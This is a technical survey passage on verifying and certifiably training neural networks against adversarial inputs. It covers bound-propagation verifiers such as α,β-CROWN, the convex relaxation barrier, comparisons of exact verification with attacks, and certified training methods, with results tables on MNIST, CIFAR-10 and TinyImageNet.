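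Early branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for every case, which is slow and hard to run on graphics processors. CROWN's bounds are much faster to compute, but they don't use the condition that defines a case. For z < 0, the example gave m ≥ 0.6, with the minimum at the input (0.6, 0.1), which is outside the case because its z is 0.5. Without these conditions, a verifier also can't recognise many cases that contain no inputs, and wastes time splitting them.

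Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) solved this in *Beta-CROWN* by adding each condition to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the example, β(x₁ − x₂) is never positive when z < 0, so adding it can only lower the right-hand side:

m ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.1 + β(x₁ − x₂)

With β = 0, the lowest value of the right-hand side over the square is 0.6. With β = 1, it becomes 2x₁ − 0.1, which is at least 1.1, the true minimum for this case. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune β and α together by gradient steps. Wang and colleagues report that this made branch and bound up to a thousand times faster than with linear programs.

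The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these parts by first trying α-CROWN on the whole region, then starting branch and bound if the bound isn't good enough. The version described in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) also used mixed-integer programming to tighten the bounds on as many inner neurons as time allowed. Bounding a case now takes only matrix multiplications, so a single graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of cases at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

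### The limit on relaxing one ReLU at a time

Better relaxations would leave fewer cases to split, but Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that there is a limit to how tight many of them can be. The graph of an unstable ReLU consists of two line segments, and the smallest convex set that contains them is a triangle, bounded below by the lines a = 0 and a = z and above by the line through the graph's end points. No convex relaxation that relates a ReLU's output only to its own input z can be tighter than this triangle, and interval propagation, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly all use such relaxations. Salman and colleagues also proved that two popular reformulations of the problem, based on Lagrange multipliers, reach the same limit.

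At ε = 0.4, the limit for the small network is −0.05. The second method reaches this limit, so no other choice of lines could complete the proof.

To find out how far existing methods were from the limit on real networks, Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to solve the triangle relaxation exactly for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The relaxation's best possible bounds were only slightly better than those of an existing fast method. PGD attacks found adversarial inputs at 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the exact relaxation could prove safe. Some of that gap could come from weak attacks, but on networks where they could compute the exact answer, most of it came from the relaxation.

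One way past the limit is to relate a ReLU's output to the separate values that make up its input. In the example, the output a of the second ReLU satisfies

a ≤ x₁ − 0.625x₂ − 0.0375

throughout the square. Checking the four corners is enough to prove this, because a ReLU of a linear function is convex. Substituting it into the margin gives m ≥ 1.625x₂ − 0.0625, which is at least 0.1, so the proof needs no split. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops inequalities of this kind into a fast algorithm whose bounds are better than any triangle-based method could achieve.

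Other methods, such as kPoly and PRIMA, bound several ReLUs together. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and a network adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂) to ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Separate triangles allow a total as high as 3. The true maximum is 2, because x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ can't both be large, and a joint constraint on the two outputs can express this. The difficulty is choosing which ReLUs to group, since a large network has far too many combinations to use them all.

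A cutting plane is a constraint that removes impossible values without removing any real ones. GCP-CROWN takes cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver and uses them when computing its bounds. BICCOS derives them from cases that branch and bound has already ruled out. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that plain β-CROWN proved robustness for 71.0% of the images on one MNIST network, GCP-CROWN for 71.5% and BICCOS for 76.0%. Attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 76.5%. On a CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 47.0%, 49.5% and 51.0%, all well below the upper limit of 65.0%.

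Branch and bound can also overcome the limit, because splitting on an unstable ReLU replaces its triangle with two exact pieces. Wang and colleagues stopped their search early and still proved more images robust than a method based on semidefinite programming, in about a thousandth of the time. Semidefinite programming gives a tighter relaxation but takes much more computation.

### Reusing what earlier steps have proved

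Recent work has focused on the number of cases and the effort spent on each. A verifier computes many linear bounds to reach its final bound, and it normally discards them if the final bound isn't positive. Zhou and colleagues instead use them to shrink the region that still needs a proof.

In the example at ε = 0.4, the second method gave the bound m ≥ 0.1875x₁ + 1.8125x₂ − 0.34375. This proves the label correct wherever the right-hand side is positive. The remaining inputs all lie in a box with x₁ between 0.6 and 0.867 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.128, which covers about 1% of the original square. In this box, x₁ − x₂ is positive, so the second ReLU is stable and m = 2x₂ − 0.1 is at least 0.1, which completes the proof after one round of clipping and without splitting on a ReLU.

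Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping, and it needs only a short formula for each input. Their other version, complete clipping, uses the constraints to tighten the bounds on individual neurons directly. With one constraint, it finds the best value of a single multiplier, much like β above. With several, it improves one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 2.47 seconds for a standard linear-programming solver that the researchers stopped early.

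They added clipping to α,β-CROWN and tested it on three benchmarks where the verifier splits the input box:

| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Cases with complete clipping | Time without clipping | Time with complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (control systems) | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

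The 96% reduction on lsnc saved only about a quarter of the time, and on nn4sys the extra work per case took more time than the reduction saved. Relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping on all three benchmarks. The number of properties proved hardly changed on them, but clipping made a larger difference on harder problems. For a network that controls a simulated drone, α,β-CROWN alone ran out of time after three days, while complete clipping finished in about 22 hours. On a set of CIFAR-100 problems, clipping increased the number of proofs from 119 to 126, or from 121 to 131 when BICCOS was also used.

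A verifier can also save time by checking cases in a better order. Branch and bound often checks them in the order it created them. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with the cases that seem most likely to contain a counterexample, based on how negative the bound is and how many splits the verifier has already made. This was up to 25 times faster on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10. Most of the benefit came on problems where a counterexample existed, because when none exists the verifier has to rule out every case and the order matters little.

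Verifying a whole test set can also be made faster, because the network processes many images in similar ways. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) checks several ε-balls together. Merging the balls at the input would include far too many other inputs, since even the two closest MNIST test images differ by 0.33 in at least one pixel. The verifier instead merges them at an inner layer, where images of the same class have more similar values. If the joint proof fails, it checks one suspect ball separately and continues with the others. On average, this was 2.3 times as fast as checking the balls one by one.

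Das and colleagues studied a related method that stores a box of values at an inner layer. The rest of the network provably gives the right label for every point in the box. If a new query's values at that layer fit inside the box, its proof can stop there. If a box covers many queries, every ReLU that is unstable for any of them is also unstable for the box, so the box may be too loose to verify. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, the usual choice of layers produced matches for only 0.5% of queries and made verification about 10% slower. Their tool tests a sample of 200 queries before deciding which layers to use, if any. It found matches for 88.7% of queries on the same network and ran 1.17 times as fast as a verifier without stored boxes.

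## What did exact verification show about attacks and defences?

When a complete verifier finishes, it determines whether a ball contains an adversarial input, regardless of how well any attack did there. Researchers can therefore use it to measure how much attacks miss and to check whether a defence moves adversarial inputs farther from the original input. In 2017, verifiers could finish only on small networks, and the first such networks of practical interest produced advice for aircraft.

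### Ten days of proofs about collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues checked ten ACAS Xu properties, some on a single network and others on dozens, which made 171 cases. Reluplex proved the property in 130 cases, found a counterexample in 36 and timed out in 5. The runs that gave an answer took about ten days in total.

Reluplex took far longer to verify large regions than small ones. One property forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when a slower intruder aircraft is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying in the same direction. Reluplex proved it for 42 networks in about five minutes each. Another property requires "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is 12,000 to 62,000 feet away, well off the aircraft's course and flying the opposite way. Reluplex needed 50 hours and more than half a million case splits to prove that for one network.

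Property 8 covers an intruder that is behind the aircraft and flying in almost the same direction. If the previous advice was "weak left", the property allows only "weak left" or "clear of conflict". Reluplex took 11 hours to find a counterexample. Simulations had already revealed this kind of disagreement between the network and the original advice table, so the counterexample confirmed a known fault.

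Katz and colleagues tested local robustness around five inputs. Three have no adversarial input within 0.1, and the other two have a robustness radius between 0.025 and 0.05. Proving that no adversarial input lies within 0.1 took 14 minutes for the third input tested and about four hours for the fifth. Katz and colleagues ran no attacks on these inputs, so their results can't be used to judge how close an attack would have come to the true radius.

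### How close do attacks come to the nearest adversarial input?

Carlini, Katz and colleagues made that comparison for Carlini and Wagner's attack in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). They trained a small MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, which still labelled 97% of digits correctly, and a second copy with adversarial training. They ran the attack on ten test images for each of the nine wrong labels, then used Reluplex in a binary search to find the true minimum distance in each case to within 0.001.

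They measured distance under both L∞ and L1. Reluplex had no absolute-value function, so they wrote |x| as ReLU(2x) − x. This added a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels, and far fewer searches finished under L1. The averages below cover only searches that finished.

| Network and norm | Searches finished | Attack's average distance | True average minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
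| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

Under L∞, the distortion found by the attack averaged about 12% above the true minimum on both networks. Under L1, it averaged about 6% above the minimum on the adversarially trained network, but only six searches finished on the ordinary network, too few to support an average. Carlini and colleagues concluded that attacks of this kind are good enough to base adversarial training on, at least for data like theirs.

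Some individual misses were much larger, and in many cases the nearest adversarial input was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found. The misses also tended to affect several target labels of the same image. For one image of a 9, on the adversarially trained network, the true minimum distance was 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and ended in a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues started it with a small step towards the true nearest input, it reached that input. An attacker would have to know the nearest input already to choose that step, and random first steps did not help much.

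An error in distance affects robust accuracy only for images whose nearest adversarial example lies near the edge of the ball. If an attack always returned a distance 12% too long, at ε = 0.1 it would miss only the images whose robustness radius lies between about 0.089 and 0.1.

The finished searches may also make the attack look better than it is. On the ordinary network, the attack found adversarial inputs at an average distance of 0.042 in the 38 finished cases but about 0.08 in the other 52, so Reluplex mostly solved the cases where an adversarial input was very close. The size of the attack's error in the unfinished cases is unknown.

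Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale with a faster verifier. They used about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for each dataset they trained three network designs in three ways. On every image they ran six attacks and added random noise, then kept the nearest adversarial input they found. On average, this input was 4.09% farther from the original image than the true nearest adversarial input on MNIST, and 2.21% farther on CIFAR-10. The error was also regular enough that a linear formula could predict the true distance from the attacks' distance almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99.

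Faster settings for the attacks gave nearly the same accuracy in about eight hours on one desktop-class machine. The full experiment, including exact verification, took about 45,000 processor-core hours. Marro and Lombardi suggest that where proofs require too much computation, strong attacks could check robustness with less, but without a formal guarantee.

The formula holds for the networks they measured, but they warn that it may not carry over to other data or defences. It could easily fail for a defence with obfuscated gradients. The networks were small, with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and after ordinary training they labelled only 48% to 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The averages leave out the cases the verifier could not solve exactly, about 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10.

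### Does adversarial training really move adversarial inputs away?

The true minimum distance to an adversarial example doesn't depend on any attack, so researchers can use it to tell whether adversarial training has made a network more robust or has only made adversarial examples harder to find.

In 35 of the L∞ cases, Reluplex finished on both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network of Carlini and colleagues. Adversarial training raised the average minimum adversarial distance in these cases from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The distances found by the attack rose by almost the same factor, from 0.042 to 0.18. The gap between the attack's distances and the true minimums was 12% before training and 11% after, so training had not merely made the attack less effective. Because the minimums are proven, no future attack can overturn the improvement in these 35 cases. Carlini and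 colleagues knew of no earlier proof of such an improvement for a defence that wasn't designed with proofs in mind.

Despite the average increase, the nearest adversarial input was closer after adversarial training in 7 of the 35 cases, by a mean of 12.8%. The factor of 4.2 is probably a little high for the network as a whole, because the attack's distances over all 90 cases, finished or not, rose by a factor of 3.5, from 0.063 to 0.219. Each case also concerns one chosen wrong label, while an image's robustness radius depends only on the nearest of the nine wrong labels.

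Proofs were easier on the adversarially trained network, where 81 of the 90 searches finished, compared with 38 on the ordinary one. This was unexpected, because the attack's distances were larger there and the binary search had a wider range to narrow down. Carlini and colleagues suspected that the adversarially trained network relied less on the nonlinearity of its ReLUs. They counted how many ReLUs switched on or off between each image and its adversarial copy, but found no significant difference between the networks. But that count compares only two points, and the difficulty of a proof depends on how many ReLUs can switch anywhere in the ball.

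### Exact robust accuracy for a whole test set

Ten images are too few for a useful estimate of robust accuracy. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) computed it exactly for the first time, over the 10,000 MNIST test images. Their verifier, MIPVerify, which Marro and Lombardi later used, passes a mixed-integer encoding of the network to Gurobi, a commercial solver.

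Gurobi's speed at verifying networks depends heavily on the bounds it is given for each ReLU's input. Katz and colleagues used one very large constant for every ReLU instead of real bounds. On eight simple questions about ACAS Xu scores, Gurobi solved three within a second each and timed out after four hours on the other five, while Reluplex solved all eight in under two minutes each. Tjeng and colleagues first computed separate lower and upper bounds for each ReLU. They used quick interval arithmetic, and slower linear programs only where the ReLU still seemed unstable. When they made the bounds symmetric by replacing both with the larger of the two, the average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes. With all its improvements, MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding minimum distances.

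The table compares accuracy under a PGD attack with verification results. Two figures in the last column mean that the verifier reached its time limit on some images. "Certified" means training on a computed upper bound of the worst-case loss.

| Images | Training | ReLUs | ε | Accuracy under PGD | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial | 400 | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 4,804 | 0.1 | 95.90% | 92.79–95.79% |
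| MNIST | Certified | 4,804 | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| MNIST | Certified | 4,804 | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| MNIST | Certified | 4,804 | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| MNIST | Certified | 4,804 | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | Certified | 6,244 | 2/255 | 51.77% | 49.80–50.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | Certified | 107,496 | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.40–22.71% |

The first row is the strongest evidence for adversarial training. PGD overestimated robust accuracy by only 0.71 points, and the network provably gives the right label throughout the ball for nine out of ten test images. The check took about ten hours on eight processors. Training included a penalty on large weights in the first layer, which helped because networks with many zero weights are easier to verify, as Tjeng and colleagues found.

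PGD did worse as ε grew. At ε = 0.1, 249 of the images that the certified network labelled correctly had an adversarial input in the ball, and PGD failed to find one for 27 of them, or 11%. At ε = 0.4 there were 2,285 such images, and PGD missed 976, or 43%. The verifier found an adversarial input for every image that PGD missed.

In most of the misses, the nearest adversarial input lay just inside the ball. When adversarial inputs exist only near the edge, few random starts lead PGD to one. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a training method could therefore make a network look robust to PGD simply by moving adversarial inputs out to just under ε. Their study of the misses used a single random start per image, so a stronger attack such as AutoAttack would probably have missed fewer.

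Exact results can also correct rankings based on weaker proofs. At ε = 0.3, Tjeng and colleagues compared the certified MNIST network in the table with a larger one of 48,064 ReLUs. An earlier, incomplete method had proved robust accuracies of at least 64.97% for the smaller network and 58.02% for the larger, which made the smaller one look safer. The true figures are 74.21% and at least 75.81%, so the larger network is more robust. PGD had ranked them correctly, with accuracies under attack of 77.30% and 80.30%. Attacks can therefore rank networks more accurately than incomplete proofs, even though they don't guarantee any network's robustness.

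### What happens on larger networks?

Whether MIPVerify finished depended largely on the number of unstable ReLUs. The certified MNIST network in the table averaged 121 unstable ReLUs per image at ε = 0.1 and took 3.5 seconds per image to verify. An adversarially trained network of the same design averaged 546 and took 136 seconds, which is why its robust accuracy remained uncertain by three percentage points. On the CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, MIPVerify reached the time limit for only 0.31% of images because fewer than 2% of the ReLUs were unstable, but that network labelled only 27% of unaltered images correctly.

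By 2026 the contrast between the two kinds of training had become extreme. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer convolutional network adversarially, then used it as the teacher for a second network of the same design, trained partly on computed bounds. They tested both on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with AutoAttack and the verifier α,β-CROWN.

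| Images | ε | Adversarially trained: under AutoAttack | Adversarially trained: proved | Certified training: under AutoAttack | Certified training: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.97% | about 0% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 93.83% | about 0% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 72.41% | about 0% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 41.99% | about 0% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
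| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 33.16% | about 0% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

For the networks with certified training, the robust accuracy measured by attack is close to the accuracy proved by verification. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the two differ by 0.02 percentage points, or two images in 10,000. The largest difference is 3.31 points, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, so AutoAttack can overestimate these networks' robust accuracy by at most that much.

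Melis and colleagues based the zeros for the adversarially trained networks on the first ten images in each setting. The verifier proved none of them robust within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ten failures show that certified accuracy is low, but if the ten images were a random sample, the true share could still be as high as about 26%. More importantly, a timeout doesn't show that an image is vulnerable, so the 72-point gap on CIFAR-10 could consist of vulnerable images that AutoAttack missed or robust images that α,β-CROWN couldn't verify.

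The smaller experiments suggest that most of the gap between the robustness estimated by attacks and the robustness proved by incomplete verifiers is due to the verifiers. Wherever researchers have obtained exact results for adversarially trained networks, the exact robustness was close to the estimate from strong attacks. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that complete verifiers often show PGD-trained networks to be strongly robust, while common incomplete verifiers fail on some of the same inputs.

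For one MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues proved a lower bound of 69.19% on robust accuracy over the test images, while known adversarial inputs gave an upper bound of 85.64%. They then set 80% of the weights in the first layer and 25% in the second to zero, which hardly changed the accuracy on unaltered images. The bounds became 81.74% and 84.97%. Most of the original gap was therefore probably due to robust images on which the verifier had run out of time.

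But this evidence has a bias that more small experiments would not remove. A verifier finishes most easily when few ReLUs are unstable, which means the network is close to linear over the ball. Gradient attacks also work best on nearly linear functions. So attacks are likely to do well in the cases with exact answers, and they may miss more adversarial inputs in the cases that no verifier can finish.

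Carlini and colleagues offer a different argument for small-scale proofs, that a defence which fails on large datasets will probably also fail on a small one, where a verifier can expose the failure. A small network is therefore a useful first test, but passing it is weak evidence that a defence will work on larger networks, because defences sometimes work on one dataset and fail on a harder one. For example, one of the best fast training methods for CIFAR-10 failed on CIFAR-100.

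The exact results also come from ordinary ReLU networks with adversarial or certified training. None of these studies verified a defence that cleans its inputs, adds randomness or otherwise obscures its gradients. Given the evidence, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's true robust accuracy at 2/255 is most plausibly near 72%, but the exact results so far give much less reason to trust the same score from an unfamiliar kind of defence.

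## Can a network be trained so that its robustness can be proved?

Adversarial training can produce a network that resists attacks on most images but that a verifier cannot prove robust, as it did for Melis and colleagues. Better verifiers would narrow this gap between measured and proved robustness. Certified training also narrows it, by adjusting the network's weights until a verifier's bounds are good enough for a proof, but this usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

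### Robust networks that resist proof

Two networks can give exactly the same scores and still differ in how hard they are to verify. Suppose a classifier with one input x has the margin 1.5 − |x|, and the region is |x| ≤ 1. The lowest margin is 0.5, so the classifier is robust there. A ReLU network can compute this margin in at least two ways:

- Network A: 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)
- Network B: 0.5 + ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

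The two formulas agree everywhere in the region. Interval arithmetic puts both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) between 0 and 1, so its upper bound on their sum is 2, although the sum never exceeds 1. For network A, the lower bound on the margin is therefore 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the answer is "unknown". In network B, the outer ReLU cuts off the impossible values, so the lower bound is 0.5, which is exact.

A single split on the sign of x would also settle network A. A large network with many unstable ReLUs can require too many such splits for the verifier to finish in time.

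Larger samples confirm that networks are hard to prove robust after adversarial training alone. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, gave a verifier up to 600 seconds for each of 500 CIFAR-10 images. The verifier proved one adversarially trained network robust on 1.2% of the images at ε = 2/255, and a second on none at 8/255. The networks' accuracy under AutoAttack on the full test set was 73.26% and 41.62%, respectively. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, however, the verifier succeeded for 17.4% of the images, about half the accuracy under attack. That network was trained with a heavier penalty on large weights, which may explain part of the difference.

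### Training on an upper bound

For a wrong class j, let gⱼ(x′) be the score of the correct class minus the score of class j at the input x′. The cross-entropy loss depends only on these gaps. An attack gives their values at one point, x_adv, while a verifier gives a number bⱼ that gⱼ never falls below anywhere in the ball. Each leads to a loss that training can minimise:

- Adversarial training: log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−gⱼ(x_adv)))
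- Certified training: log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−bⱼ))

The true worst-case loss lies between the two, so a certified loss below log 2, or about 0.69, proves that the network is robust for that image.

The two-input classifier with margin ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 shows how much the losses can differ. At ε = 0.4 its lowest margin is 0.1, so an attack that finds the worst point gives a loss of 0.64. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.7 on the margin, for a loss of 1.10, and the best single line above the ReLU gives −0.05, for a loss of 0.72. The classifier is robust, but both certified losses are too high to prove it, so training would keep changing the weights.

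Interval bounds are convenient for this purpose because computing them takes only additions, multiplications and ReLUs, as running the network does. Ordinary training software can therefore calculate how each weight affects the bound.

### From linear bounds to intervals

The first methods of this kind for ReLU networks appeared in 2018. Wong and Kolter trained on linear bounds equivalent to DeepZ's. Raghunathan and colleagues used semidefinite programming, which has remained limited to smaller networks. DiffAI used abstract interpretation during training, with either boxes alone or a mixture of boxes and zonotopes.

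Also in 2018, Gowal and colleagues trained on plain interval bounds, a method called interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP training is difficult to start because intervals are extremely wide in an untrained network. With a common choice of random starting weights, a layer with 1,000 inputs widens intervals about 36-fold before the ReLU. Training can shrink the intervals by switching neurons off, but a neuron that never activates receives no gradient and is hard to reactivate.

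The usual remedy is to increase ε gradually. In De Palma's CIFAR-10 runs at 2/255, ε rises from zero to its full value over 80 of the 160 epochs. In 2021 Shi and colleagues made this gradual increase shorter and more stable by choosing smaller starting weights, normalising each layer's values, and adding a penalty for wide intervals and unbalanced neurons.

CROWN-IBP combines interval bounds on the hidden layers, which take little computation, with linear bounds carried back from the output only once. Training this way takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training. As training proceeds, the full method relies less on this combined bound and more on the plain interval bound.

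How a network is trained affects which bounds are precise enough to prove its robustness. Das and colleagues tested queries in which a limited set of pixels could take any value. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, interval bounds proved 14.4% of the queries and DeepZ proved 58.1%. For another network, which had certified training against altered patches, interval bounds proved 98.9% and DeepZ proved 97.6%.

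### Why do tighter bounds train worse networks?

In experiments, tighter bounds have been worse training targets, even though they are closer to the true worst-case loss. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same MNIST network with five relaxations at ε = 0.3. They measured tightness by applying each relaxation to one ordinary network and taking the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε.

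| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals only at unstable ReLUs) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP without the shift to intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest relaxation gave the best network. Jovanović and colleagues proved that the relaxations themselves can't be the cause when one is always tighter than another, as hBox is than intervals. On the best network that interval training could produce, hBox can prove robustness for every image that intervals can, so the best network for hBox must be at least as good. Training with hBox does worse because gradient descent fails to find that network.

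They offer two reasons. The first is that some relaxations make the loss jump. CROWN, for example, switches between two lines as the lower bound for an unstable ReLU. For inputs between −1 and 1, it uses the line z, which gives the output a lower bound of −1. If the upper end of the range falls to 0.99, CROWN switches to the flat line, and the bound jumps to 0. The gradient on one side of the jump gives no information about the other side. hBox and the version of CROWN-IBP in the table also have jumps, but intervals do not.

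DeepZ has no jumps, but it has the second problem, sensitivity. The slope of its lines is u/(u − l), where l and u are bounds that depend on the weights of all the earlier layers. A small change in those weights can therefore sharply change the gradient of the loss, so a computed gradient is soon out of date. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair individual relaxations and found that improving one property often made another worse.

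Their account fits the table, but three properties could explain many different results when there are only five relaxations. Other researchers have proposed that tight relaxations restrict the network too much during training. Later work has tried to smooth the loss for tight relaxations, but intervals were still the most effective choice when *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared the leading methods.

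Interval training can succeed only if networks with good interval bounds can represent more than simple functions. Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that for any continuous function, some ReLU network comes as close to it as desired and also has interval bounds close to the function's true range. Network B above is a small example. Such a network need not be small, however, and training may not find it. Jovanović and colleagues note that real networks remain far from this theoretical limit. De Palma also cites later work in which tighter relaxations allow greater representational power, so intervals may limit what networks of practical size can represent.

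### Mixing attacks with bounds

Pure interval training makes a network easy to prove but restricts it heavily. Newer methods train on something between the attack's loss and the interval loss:

- SABR first runs an attack, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around the input that the attack found.
- TAPS splits the network in two. It uses intervals for the earlier layers and an attack inside the resulting box for the later ones, so that the overestimate and the underestimate partly cancel. STAPS combines this with SABR's small box.
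- MTL-IBP simply averages the two losses, as (1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss.

The best α depends strongly on the size of the ball. For CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues set it to 0.01 at ε = 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Even a weight of 0.01 can matter, because the interval loss can be very large. If intervals bound a gap at −100, the interval loss is about 100, which adds about 1 to the total after weighting.

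A mixed loss is no longer an upper bound, so a low value does not prove anything, even for a training image. The guarantee comes from running a verifier on the finished network. Mao and colleagues compared three verifiers on CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255:

| Training | Proved by intervals | Proved by CROWN-IBP | Proved with branch and bound | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
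| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

Interval bounds can prove almost nothing about the MTL-IBP network, even though they helped to train it. But branch and bound proves robustness on more images for this network than for either of the others. The small interval term seems to be enough to keep the number of case splits manageable. Mao and colleagues sampled random points from each ball and saw 1.53% of the network's ReLUs switch on or off. Interval bounds show that at most 3.42% can switch. For the IBP network, the corresponding figures are 0.97% and 1.26%.

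The extra accuracy makes verification slower. Training the MTL-IBP network took about 10 hours on one graphics processor, and verifying its test images took about 75 hours. For the IBP network, training took about 3 hours and verification about 36.

As α falls and the interval term shrinks, accuracy on unaltered images keeps rising, but certified accuracy rises only at first, then collapses as the network becomes too hard to verify. At small ε, the networks with the highest certified accuracy have the loosest intervals. Mao and colleagues found no such clear relationship at larger ε, where reducing the interval term carelessly can lower certified accuracy.

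### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 train the certified network by distillation, using an adversarially trained network as the teacher. The teacher provides more information than a label alone.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, uses the values just before the final layer. It penalises the distance between the student's values and the teacher's values for the unaltered image. Ideally the penalty would use the largest distance in the ball, but this is as impractical to compute as the worst-case loss. CC-Dist therefore mixes the distance at an attacked input with an interval bound on the distance, using the same α as in its main loss.

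De Palma trained six networks with the teacher and six without it in each setting. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher raised average accuracy on unaltered images from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. The 95% confidence intervals did not overlap for either measure. At 8/255, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 54.13% to 55.18%, but certified accuracy hardly changed, at 35.05% with the teacher and 34.89% without it.

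Melis and colleagues use the teacher's output probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, asks the student to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered one, and adds the ordinary interval loss:

(1 − α) · KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α × interval loss

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. With an ordinary label, the attack loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, so there is no finite target for that lead. The teacher's probabilities provide one. For example, if the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the student's score for "cat" should exceed its score for "dog" by log 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

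The student must be trained on attacked images for this to work. When Melis and colleagues removed the interval term and matched the student to the teacher only on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 was 30.72%, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. Matching on attacked images raised the student's accuracy to 73.62%.

In a direct comparison at 2/255, Melis and colleagues report certified accuracy of 65.20% for AD-CERT and 59.80% for CC-Dist. But they had tuned the settings for AD-CERT, and De Palma's own CC-Dist network reached 64.60%, so much of the 5.4-point lead probably comes from the choice of settings and teacher. A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily help. On TinyImageNet, De Palma tried a larger teacher that was more accurate on both unaltered and attacked images, and the student turned out worse.

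### The price of a proof

The table gives accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images ("clean") and certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues measured the methods from IBP to MTL-IBP, De Palma measured CC-Dist, and Melis and colleagues measured AD-CERT. The figures for SortNet, which uses a different kind of network, come from its designers.

| Method | Clean, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 2/255 | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Certified, ε = 8/255 |
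|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 61.27% | 49.96% | 35.25% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 51.49% | 35.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
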